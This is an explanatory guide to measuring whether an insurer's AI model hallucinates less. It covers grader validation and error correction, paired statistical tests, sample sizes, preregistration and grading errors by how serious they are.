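The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that people had accepted, often because the answer was accurate but vague. People found 28.0% of the answers wrong and the grader 37.9%. The grader therefore overstated the error rate by about a third, which readers could not tell from the agreement figure alone.

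Two graders can also agree that a text contains errors without agreeing on what they are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of texts, but the overlap between their marks scored only 0.34 out of 1 on the more generous of two measures. The model Gemma 3 marked 85 errors, and its overlap with the first person's marks scored 0.16. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) guards against this by giving a grader credit only when its description of an error matches a known one.

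Combining AI graders can help. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a jury of ten language models to check whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. The jury's kappa against the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, and the jury did much better than any single model. But the task was closer to finding omissions than hallucinations, and a jury can't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

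### What OpenAI's 75% agreement establishes

OpenAI used a language model to grade GPT-5's answers to ChatGPT prompts. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted from the answers, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

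That finding is plausible. Cecil and Freedman found much the same. So did Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries that people had already labelled. Where both models disagreed with the human label, adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. But the adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, could see the models' reasons. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the label, they accepted its verdict in only 1 of 12 cases on the first dataset and 3 of 10 on the second.

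The 75% figure is hard to interpret. The grader marked an average of about 10% of claims wrong across the four models OpenAI compared. If that rate is right, a program that marked every claim true would agree with perfect reviewers on about 90% of a random sample, more than the grader's 75%. OpenAI's sample may have contained more errors than a random sample would, or the human reviewers may have wrongly rejected many true claims. OpenAI doesn't say which in the system card.

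OpenAI used an AI grader to check claims made by gpt-5-thinking and o3, but doesn't report how often the grader flagged true claims as errors. A grader can catch more errors than people do and also raise more false alarms. Human reviewers judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so their check can't reveal errors in claims the grader missed. OpenAI also gives one figure for agreement between the grader and the reviewers, not one per model, so outsiders can't tell whether the grader judged both models equally well.

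The grader still probably didn't produce the whole improvement. If gpt-5-thinking and o3 made errors equally often, the grader would have to catch about two-thirds fewer of them in gpt-5-thinking's answers than in o3's, and a change in writing style is unlikely to cause so large a drop. The validation supports the claim that gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors, but not the exact size of the reduction.

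OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still uses a language model grader with web access, and its section on hallucinations doesn't report how often the grader agrees with people. The 75% agreement rate from 2025 can't substitute for that figure, because the models that write the answers have changed.

### Correcting the measured rate

Two figures describe a grader better than agreement does:

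- **Sensitivity** is the share of flawed answers that the grader flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound answers that the grader passes.

In the legal example, sensitivity was 27.1 / 28.0, or 97%, and specificity was 61.2 / 72.0, or 85%.

The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language model graders:

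true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the insurer's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and flags 9% of version A's answers and 6% of version B's. A's true rate is (0.09 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 7.8%, and B's is (0.06 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 3.9%. The true rate fell by half, while the observed rate fell by only a third, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both observed rates.

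This calculation assumes that the grader judges both versions equally well. If version B writes more fluently and cites plan sections more often, the grader may miss more of its errors. If the grader's sensitivity on B's answers is only 0.415, the same 6% appears without any improvement. Per 1,000 answers, the three cases look like this:

| | Flawed answers | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Total flagged |
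|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 78 | 62 | 28 | 90 |
| B, if it has really improved | 39 | 31 | 29 | 60 |
| B, if the grader misses more of its errors | 78 | 32 | 28 | 60 |

The totals don't distinguish between the last two rows. The last row is more likely if the product team revised B repeatedly until the grader passed its answers, because that process removes only the errors the grader can find.

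### Why each version needs its own validation

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting for grader error can make a comparison of two models less accurate when the correction uses one estimate of the grader's accuracy for both. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a standard exam. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% confidence intervals for both estimates excluded zero, so an analyst using either one would have wrongly concluded with confidence that Qwen was more accurate.

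The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity was only about 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers, barely better than guessing, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake in the inputs. Fiedler recommends reporting the quantity for each model, along with the difference between the models. A large difference is a clear warning against using one shared correction for both models, but a small difference doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the difference was within the margin of error and the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen.

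These were small models on exam questions with known answers, and the insurer's grader may be much better. An affordable remedy is to have people label a sample of A's answers and a separate sample of B's, then calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each system.

The samples need to contain enough errors to estimate the grader's sensitivity. If B's true rate is 4%, a random sample of 300 answers will contain about 12 flawed ones, and an estimate from 12 cases could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The insurer can have people check extra answers the grader flagged, as long as it weights the results to correct for that selection. It must also check plenty of answers the grader passed, since those contain the errors it missed.

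### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a small human-labelled sample with a large machine-graded one, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In the form that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out, the estimate is:

human rate on the small sample + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the small sample)

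Suppose the grader flags 6% of 5,000 answers from version B. People check another 500, which the insurer drew at random from the same test, and find errors in 4.8%. The grader flags 7% of those 500. By the grader's count, the smaller sample was a little worse than average, so 4.8% is probably a little too high. With the weight λ at 1, the estimate is 4.8% + (6% − 7%), or 3.8%. With λ at 0.5, it is 4.3%.

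The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, even when the grader is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also explains. The weight affects only its precision. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and a true rate of 3.9%, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a best weight of just under a half. The 500 human checks are then about as informative as 780 would be without the grader. Giving the grader full weight would make the estimate less precise than if the insurer had ignored the grader.

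Lee and colleagues work out when the older correction is more precise than having people grade the same number of answers. With errors this rare, the insurer's grader doesn't meet their condition, so the 500 human verdicts alone would be more precise.

Lee and colleagues defend the older formula on other grounds. Prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if errors are more common in the human-labelled sample than in the large one, as they would be if people checked only difficult questions. The older formula still works in that case if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both samples. An insurer that can draw a random sample from each version's answers should use prediction-powered inference. It should also choose the sample size in advance, because *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual confidence interval is otherwise invalid.

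Both methods correct the grader towards the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels carry over into the estimate. If the people are like Cecil and Freedman's first-pass reviewers and miss 80% of the errors, the estimate will be precise but wrong. It is better to have 300 answers that people have checked carefully against the documents than 3,000 that they have skimmed.

### How much the scoring method can matter

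*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much results depend on the scoring method. The study took five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests, and separated each one's prompts from its scorer (the grading model with its instructions, rubric and threshold). Thirteen open models answered all the prompts once, and every scorer graded the same replies.

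The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of replies to its prompts unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench marked about 12% unsafe. Across the study, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

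The effect is probably smaller for hallucinations, because whether a reply is harmful depends on where one draws the line, whereas a stated copayment of $40 is either right or wrong. Even within the harm benchmarks, models' rankings were more consistent for concrete categories such as fraud than for privacy or hate. Similarly, I'd expect graders to agree more about copayments than about whether an inference goes beyond the source.

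The scoring method affects hallucination results. In Ding and colleagues' summaries, GPT-5's hallucination rate was 6% or 22%, depending on how one treated the uncertain sentences. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two automatic methods with human labels. Agreement was 0.72 for a language model grader and 0.14 for ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words.

In the harm study, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whichever scorer graded them, but one model in the middle moved nine places. Versions A and B are probably close in quality, so their order could also depend on the scorer. The insurer should grade both with identical settings, then repeat the comparison with a second, equally reasonable grader. If the winner changes, the evidence is too weak to say which version hallucinates less.

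### Graders and detectors

A hallucination detector runs inside the product while the member waits. It estimates whether a draft answer is likely to be wrong, so that the system can block the draft or pass the question to staff. A grader measures errors afterward, so it can take as long as it needs, and it has expected answers to compare against.

Semantic entropy is a well-known detection method. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that all give a copayment of $40 have an entropy of 0. If five give $40, three give $20 and two give $60, the entropy is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. But if the search keeps finding last year's plan, with its $20 copayment, all ten answers will give $20 and the detector will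 miss the error because the entropy is again 0.

Other detectors resemble graders. *HalluScan* (2026) includes one that uses a second model to split the answer into claims and calculate the share that the context doesn't support. CHECK, a detector for clinical models in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025), is a classifier trained on statements that a language model had labelled as fact or hallucination. Three scientists reviewed a subset of those labels. A classifier trained this way is likely to repeat the labelling model's consistent mistakes.

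The insurer should not use the same program to block drafts and to grade the system. If version B blocks every draft that its detector flags, and the insurer then grades B with that detector, the measured hallucination rate will be close to zero however many errors reach members. The insurer should treat the detector as part of the frozen system under test and use an independent grader, with its own human-labelled sample, to judge the answers that get through. It should also count the sound answers that the detector blocks, because the members who would have received them have to wait for staff.

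## Showing that the rate has fallen

Suppose the graders find that version B hallucinates on 5% of the test questions. That figure alone doesn't show a reduction, because the insurer's members may currently get wrong answers only 4% of the time. To show that the rate has fallen, the insurer has to measure the current rate in the same way and rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

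### Choosing the baseline

The best baseline is usually whatever members would get if the insurer didn't launch version B, which here is version A plus the staff who answer the questions A declines. The insurer should run A again on the same questions as B, with the same graders. A's rate from an old launch report isn't comparable, because it came from different questions and perhaps a different definition of a hallucination.

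A rival product is the right baseline when the insurer is deciding what to buy. The rival needs the same plan documents and a competent set-up. If the product team has spent six months adjusting B and one afternoon installing the rival, the comparison mostly measures the difference in effort.

Human work is the hardest baseline to measure. Staff who know they are being tested may look up rules they would normally answer from memory, so it is better to grade answers they have already sent. The answers should come from many employees, and the graders shouldn't know who or what wrote each one. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that human baselines be statistically robust too. Two errors in 50 staff answers is a rate of 4%, but that result is consistent with true rates from about 1% to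 13%.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose version A is wrong 8% of the time, its replacement, version B, 5%, and the staff who do the same job 4%. Version B is wrong less often than version A but more often than the staff.

### Asking both systems the same questions

In a paired design, both systems answer the same questions. Suppose A and B each answer 1,000, with these results:

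| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 900 | 20 | 920 |
| A wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The error rate falls by 3.0 percentage points, from 8% to 5%. A different 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different figure, so the insurer should report a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 tests.

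These methods are old, but developers of language models were slow to adopt them. Miller (2024), who works at the AI company Anthropic, set them out for AI testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and noted that the industry tends to print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead is more than noise. Miller treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees in full. This describes the insurer's test well if the insurer sampled the questions at random from members' requests.

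If A and B had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from test to test, would be

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 1.10 points.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.8 to 5.2 points.

For the paired calculation, score each question +1 if only A got it wrong, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is again 3.0 points, and its standard error is

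√((0.07 − 0.03²) / 1,000) = 0.83 points,

where 0.07 is the share of questions on which one version was right and the other wrong. The interval now runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points.

Pairing helps because both versions tend to get the same hard questions wrong. In an unpaired test, B might look better only because it happened to get easier questions. Both versions were wrong on 30 of the same questions, compared with about four expected by chance. If the overlap had been no greater than chance, pairing would not have made the test more precise. With the overlap observed, an unpaired test would need about 1,750 questions per version to be as precise.

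The gain from pairing is larger when the two systems are closely related. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare language models with faster or compressed copies, which share most of their errors with the originals. With figures typical of such comparisons, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.3 for the insurer.

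Companies usually announce relative reductions, which are less precise than they look. B made 37.5% fewer errors than A, but the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 19% to 52%.

#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether luck could explain the gap. It uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, here 70 of the 1,000, because the rest don't help to show which version is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these "fixes" and "breaks". Version B has 50 fixes, where it is right and A was wrong, and 20 breaks, where the reverse is true.

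If the versions were equally good, each of the 70 disagreements would be as likely to be a break as a fix, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9.

A result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that equally good systems would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. A slightly more cautious formula, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), first subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts and gives 12.0. An exact coin-toss calculation shows that a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 2,300 tests.

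Luck is therefore a poor explanation for B's lead. The test can't rule out other explanations, such as a question set built from A's failures or a grader that misses more of B's errors.

On a small test, the same percentages would be weak evidence. With 100 questions, B would fix five errors and introduce two. Errors would still have fallen by 37.5%, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. Even a large gap can be due to chance. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was 14.3 points less accurate than GPT-4o-mini on German questions with incomplete context. Two equally accurate models would differ by that much about 39% of the time.

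A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two systems are equally good, since a small enough test will rarely detect a difference even if there is one. If the insurer wants to claim that B is no worse than its staff, it should decide before the test the largest increase in the error rate it would accept, perhaps one percentage point, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit.

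The number of changed answers isn't evidence that the rate has fallen either. Kübler and colleagues ran two compressed versions of the model Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. On about 9% of the questions, each version was right where the original was wrong, or the reverse. In one version the fixes and new mistakes almost cancelled out, while the other lost 0.79 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain. An insurer that reads through B's changed answers will find many fixes and many new mistakes whether or not accuracy has changed, so it has to count them.

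### When the new version declines more questions

Declined questions have counted as error-free in the comparison so far. Suppose A answered 950 of the 1,000 questions and B only 800.

| | Version A | Version B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 950 | 800 | |
| Hallucinated answers | 80 | 50 | |
| Errors per question | 8.0% | 5.0% | 37.5% |
| Errors per answer | 8.4% | 6.25% | 26% |

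If B had made errors at A's rate per answer, it would have made about 67 in its 800 answers. So answering less often accounts for about 13 of the 30 errors that B avoided.

The members whose questions B declined still need an answer. If staff handle these questions and get 4% of them wrong, the system and staff together make 82 errors per 1,000 questions with A and 58 with B, a fall of 29%. If the declined questions are hard and staff get 10% of them wrong, the figures are 85 and 70, a fall of 18%. The insurer also has to pay for the extra staff work, because at 50,000 questions a month B would send 10,000 to staff, compared with 2,500 for A.

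Even the 26% fall in errors per answer may not mean that B answers the same questions more accurately. B could have declined the hardest questions and done no better than A on the rest. One check is to repeat the paired comparison on only the questions both versions answered, although this leaves out the ones where they behave most differently.

A better check is to plot error against coverage, the share of questions a system answers. This requires a confidence score for each answer, perhaps from a hallucination detector. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, removes the least confident ones step by step, and records the error rate among the answers that remain. The resulting line is called a risk-coverage curve. Here are three points from an invented pair of curves:

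| Coverage | A: errors per answer | B: errors per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

In live use, A runs at 95% coverage and B at 80%, so B has a lower error rate. But A makes fewer errors at equal coverage. The insurer could reduce the error rate more by keeping A and making it decline more often, which might only mean changing one setting. If the curves cross, the better version depends on how many questions the insurer can pass to staff.

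Shorter answers can also make the hallucination rate appear to fall. Suppose A makes 10 claims per answer and B makes 6, and each flawed answer contains one wrong claim. A then gets 0.84% of its claims wrong and B gets 1.04% wrong. B has fewer flawed answers only because it makes fewer claims. When the insurer reports a fall in the hallucination rate, it should therefore also publish coverage, claims per answer and omissions. If hallucinations fell by 30 per 1,000 answers while omissions rose from 40 to 90, few members would consider B an improvement.

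### When a test finds no errors

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when a system makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width around 0%, even if the test had only five questions.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a perfect result too surprising. If each answer has a chance *p* of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

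(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If graders find no errors in 300 answers, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At 50,000 questions a month, that still allows up to 500 hallucinated answers.

A company that Texas's attorney general investigated had advertised a hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. To support such a claim by random testing, graders would have to review 300,000 independent answers and find no errors. At 15 minutes per answer, the review would take 75,000 hours, or more than 35 years for one full-time employee. If the graders overlook half of all errors, they would need 600,000 answers.

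A single error raises the requirement a good deal:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Answers needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 775,000 |

The company may also fail the test even if its claim is true. A system with a true error rate of 0.9 in 100,000 would have only about a 7% chance of giving 300,000 answers without an error. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 1.3 million.

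Few organisations can afford such a test before launch. Breaking parts of the system on purpose is cheaper, but an overall rate calculated this way is only as reliable as the estimate of how often each part fails. It also leaves out any failures that nobody thought to create.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The insurer should calculate the size of the test before running it. For a paired comparison, Miller gives a formula that amounts to

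*n* = 7.85 × variance / (difference)²,

where the variance is that of the +1, −1 and 0 scores. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For the insurer's fall of 3 points, *n* is 7.85 × 0.0691 / 0.03², or about 600 questions, so its test of 1,000 was large enough. Miller's own example assumes more variable scores and needs 969 questions to detect 3 points, which is why Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

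Rare errors require much larger tests. The next table shows how many questions the insurer would need to detect that the error rate has halved, assuming A also makes half of B's errors.

| Fall in the error rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 8% to 4% | 385 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,100 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 31,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 314,000 |

In every row A makes about 31 errors and B about half as many. The precision of the comparison depends on how many errors the graders find, so even a large test gives an imprecise comparison if it turns up few errors. Smaller improvements also take more questions to detect. A fall from 8% to 6% needs about 1,560 questions, four times as many as a fall from 8% to 4%.

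Graders can skip the pairs in which A and B give the same answer in substance, because both are then right or both are wrong. If the versions agree on 850 of 1,000 questions, graders need to check only the other 150 pairs to count the fixes and breaks. Those counts give the fall in percentage points but not either version's error rate, so the insurer couldn't report a relative reduction such as 37.5% without grading a sample of the matching answers too.

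Kübler and colleagues save work in a similar way by dropping questions whose result is unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Without those questions, the test still detected 86% to 89% of the changes in two compressed versions of the model. The method suits frequent checks on small updates, but it is riskier for a new system like B, which may fail on questions that A always gets right.

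### Repeated runs and related questions

Most language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Some variation remains even with the temperature at zero. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, or moved it to other hardware or software that should not have affected its answers, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On the insurer's test that would be 13 to 28 questions, which is sizeable compared with the 70 on which A and B disagree.

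Running A twice on the same questions shows how much of the disagreement is noise of this kind. Averaging several runs of each question reduces the noise. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. There, a second run cuts the variance of the measured score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the test still contains the same questions.

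Five runs of 1,000 questions therefore don't amount to 5,000 independent results, so the insurer should average the five results for each question and calculate the paired interval from the 1,000 averages. McNemar's test in its basic form can't use these averages because it needs a single right or wrong result for each question. The insurer shouldn't lower the temperature to get steadier results unless it will also deploy the system at the lower temperature, because changing the temperature changes the system under test.

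Whether the insurer should pay for more runs or more questions depends on which kind of accuracy it wants to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because a different selection of questions could have given a different result, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The insurer needs to know accuracy on the wider population, because its members will ask questions that aren't in the test, so it should pay for more questions.

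NIST also recommends a type of statistical model that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its tests, language models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. More of the variation was between questions on the table problems, while the language models answered repeated questions less consistently on the logic problems. Extra questions would therefore help the insurer more with errors like those on the table problems, and extra runs would help more with errors like those on the logic problems. These statistical models require additional assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

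If the plan documents give the wrong copayment, every question about it will probably fail, so ten such questions provide little more information than one. Statisticians call a group of related questions like this a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated without accounting for clustering. On another reading test, the difference was only 10%.

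Suppose the insurer's 1,000 questions cover only 100 topics, with ten wordings each, and the correlation between scores within a topic is 0.3. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1.92. The interval for B's improvement then runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points instead of 1.4 to 4.6, so it no longer rules out that B is no better than A. Testing every question in 100 sampled conversations has the same problem, which a simple random sample of individual requests avoids.

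### Fixing the analysis in advance

A team that looks for an improvement in enough places is likely to find one by chance. If A and B are equally good and the team compares them on 20 separate topics, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the result on each topic would have to be significant at 0.25%. Trying several statistical methods on the same data creates the same risk. Kübler and colleagues combine results from several benchmarks in three ways and raise an alarm if any of the three is significant at 5%, so their false alarm rate could be as high as 15% in the worst case.

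Tuning on the test set is a less visible form of the same mistake. Suppose the product team writes ten sets of instructions for B, all with a true error rate of 8%, and tests each on 1,000 questions. The lowest measured rate will be about 6.7%, or somewhat higher if the sets tend to fail on the same questions. The team will choose that set and report a 16% improvement, even though its true error rate is still 8%.

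The final test must therefore contain only questions that nobody used to improve the system. NAAIMES calls breaking this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in adjusting a test. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but adds that absolute numbers usually matter more than percentages. With 1,500 graded questions, a 20% share would leave the insurer only 300 for the final test, half the number it needs to detect a fall of 3 points. The insurer should set aside 600 first and tune on the others. Different wordings of one question should go into the same part, or the team will in effect have seen some of the final test while tuning.

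If B fails the final test and the team uses the failures to fix it, the test questions have become tuning questions, and the next final test needs new ones.

Preregistration means writing down the plan before seeing any results. NAAIMES considers it best practice, and includes drafting the report of the results before the testers have access to the model. The network's guidance builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026 that NIST wrote partly for organisations that deploy AI. Both concern automated tests, but preregistration works equally well when people grade the answers. The insurer's plan should state:

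- the baseline, and the exact configuration of both versions;
- the definition of a hallucination and the main unit, such as errors per question;
- how it will draw the questions, how many it will use, and how many times it will run each one;
- how it will count declined questions, and what fall in coverage or rise in omissions it will accept;
- the grader and its instructions;
- the statistical test, and the result that would count as an improvement.

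The plan should also specify when the test ends. If the team checks the results after every 100 questions and stops as soon as B is significantly ahead, ten checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. Some methods allow early checks without raising that chance, but the team has to choose one before the test starts.

The insurer can still explore the data afterwards, for example to see whether B does worse on hearing aids, as long as it labels any findings as hypotheses for the next test. Registration also makes it harder to hide a disappointing result, such as the failure of the main hypothesis in OpenAI's replay study.

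## Grading how serious each error is

In the paired test of 1,000 questions, version A made 80 errors and version B made 50. Those totals count a wrong phone number the same as a false assurance that a scan needs no approval. Suppose the graders go back and mark an error as serious if it could leave a member with a large bill or delay their treatment. If each serious error is 20 times as harmful as a minor one, the totals are:

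| | Serious errors | Minor errors | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 8 | 72 | 80 | 8 × 20 + 72 = 232 |
| Version B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 × 20 + 40 = 240 |

B made 37.5% fewer errors than A, but its weighted harm was 3% higher. A team could easily produce this result by accident, because nine in ten of A's errors are minor and a team trying to lower the total will mostly find and fix minor ones.

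### How severity scales are built

The severity of an error is how bad the consequences would be if nobody corrected it, which has little to do with how wrong the text looks. For example, dropping "not" from a sentence about an insurer's approval can do more damage than inventing a whole paragraph about the insurer's history.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, graded errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential death). GPT-4 summarised doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco, and 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination. An emergency physician scored every error. Hallucinations averaged only 0.42 on this scale, and many were fairly harmless, such as a routine instruction that wasn't in the original note. But one scored 6, where GPT-4 wrote that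 a patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the diagnosis was migraine.

An average severity score hides a single error that might kill (level 7). It also treats the steps of the scale as equal, so seven errors that might cause inconvenience (level 1) count as much as one that might kill. It is better to report how many errors fall at each level.

England's National Health Service (NHS) uses five levels. The middle column below shortens its descriptions, and the last column suggests equivalents for the insurer.

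| Level | NHS description | Possible result of an insurer's error |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or inconvenience | A member calls the wrong number |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma | An unexpected bill for $300 |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | A bill for several thousand dollars |
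| Major | One death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery | A member goes without cancer treatment that the plan covers |
| Catastrophic | The same as "major", but for several people | Several members go without it |

The NHS scale raises any harm by one level if it affects several people. This suits language model systems, because one outdated document can mislead everyone who asks about its subject. But the insurer shouldn't count the same harm twice. If it grades a fault, such as the outdated document, the grade should reflect how many members the fault affected. If it grades answers one by one, it should grade each as affecting a single member, because the count already includes the repeated errors.

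Graders also need a rule about which outcome to consider, since almost any error could end in disaster with enough bad luck. A sensible rule is to grade each error by the worst outcome that could reasonably be expected from it.

### Hazard analysis

Makers of medical devices combine severity with likelihood in a hazard analysis. The international standard for this is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971. It uses four main terms:

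- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm.
- A **hazardous situation** is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard.
- **Risk** combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity.

For the insurer, a false statement that an MRI needs no approval is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a member who has read the statement is about to book the scan, and the harm is the bill. ISO's definition of harm doesn't clearly cover a medical bill, so the insurer should add financial loss. The definition of risk uses the probability of the harm, which is lower than the probability of the error because some members will never book the scan.

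The manufacturer lists the hazards that could arise from the intended use and from foreseeable misuse, estimates each risk, and decides whether it is acceptable. The manufacturer reduces any unacceptable risk and checks that the fix creates no new one. For example, a filter would create a new risk if it deleted true warnings about approval. The manufacturer then judges the remaining risk as a whole and keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale.

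A similar standard in England, DCB0129, requires makers of health software to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The current version dates from 2018 and, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, does not adequately address the risks of AI.

A risk matrix turns likelihood and severity into one score. This one comes from the clinical safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

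| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable. A score of 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical. A score of 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a score of 1 needs no action. ISO, by contrast, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't specify any levels.

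### Serious errors in clinical notes

Researchers who test language models on medical text have seldom done this kind of analysis. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues) reviewed 30 studies published between January 2019 and June 2024. Only one analysed the risks to patients, and ten relied entirely on automatic scores. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of 11 specialists agreed such studies should assess both how often a model hallucinates and what the clinical impact would be.

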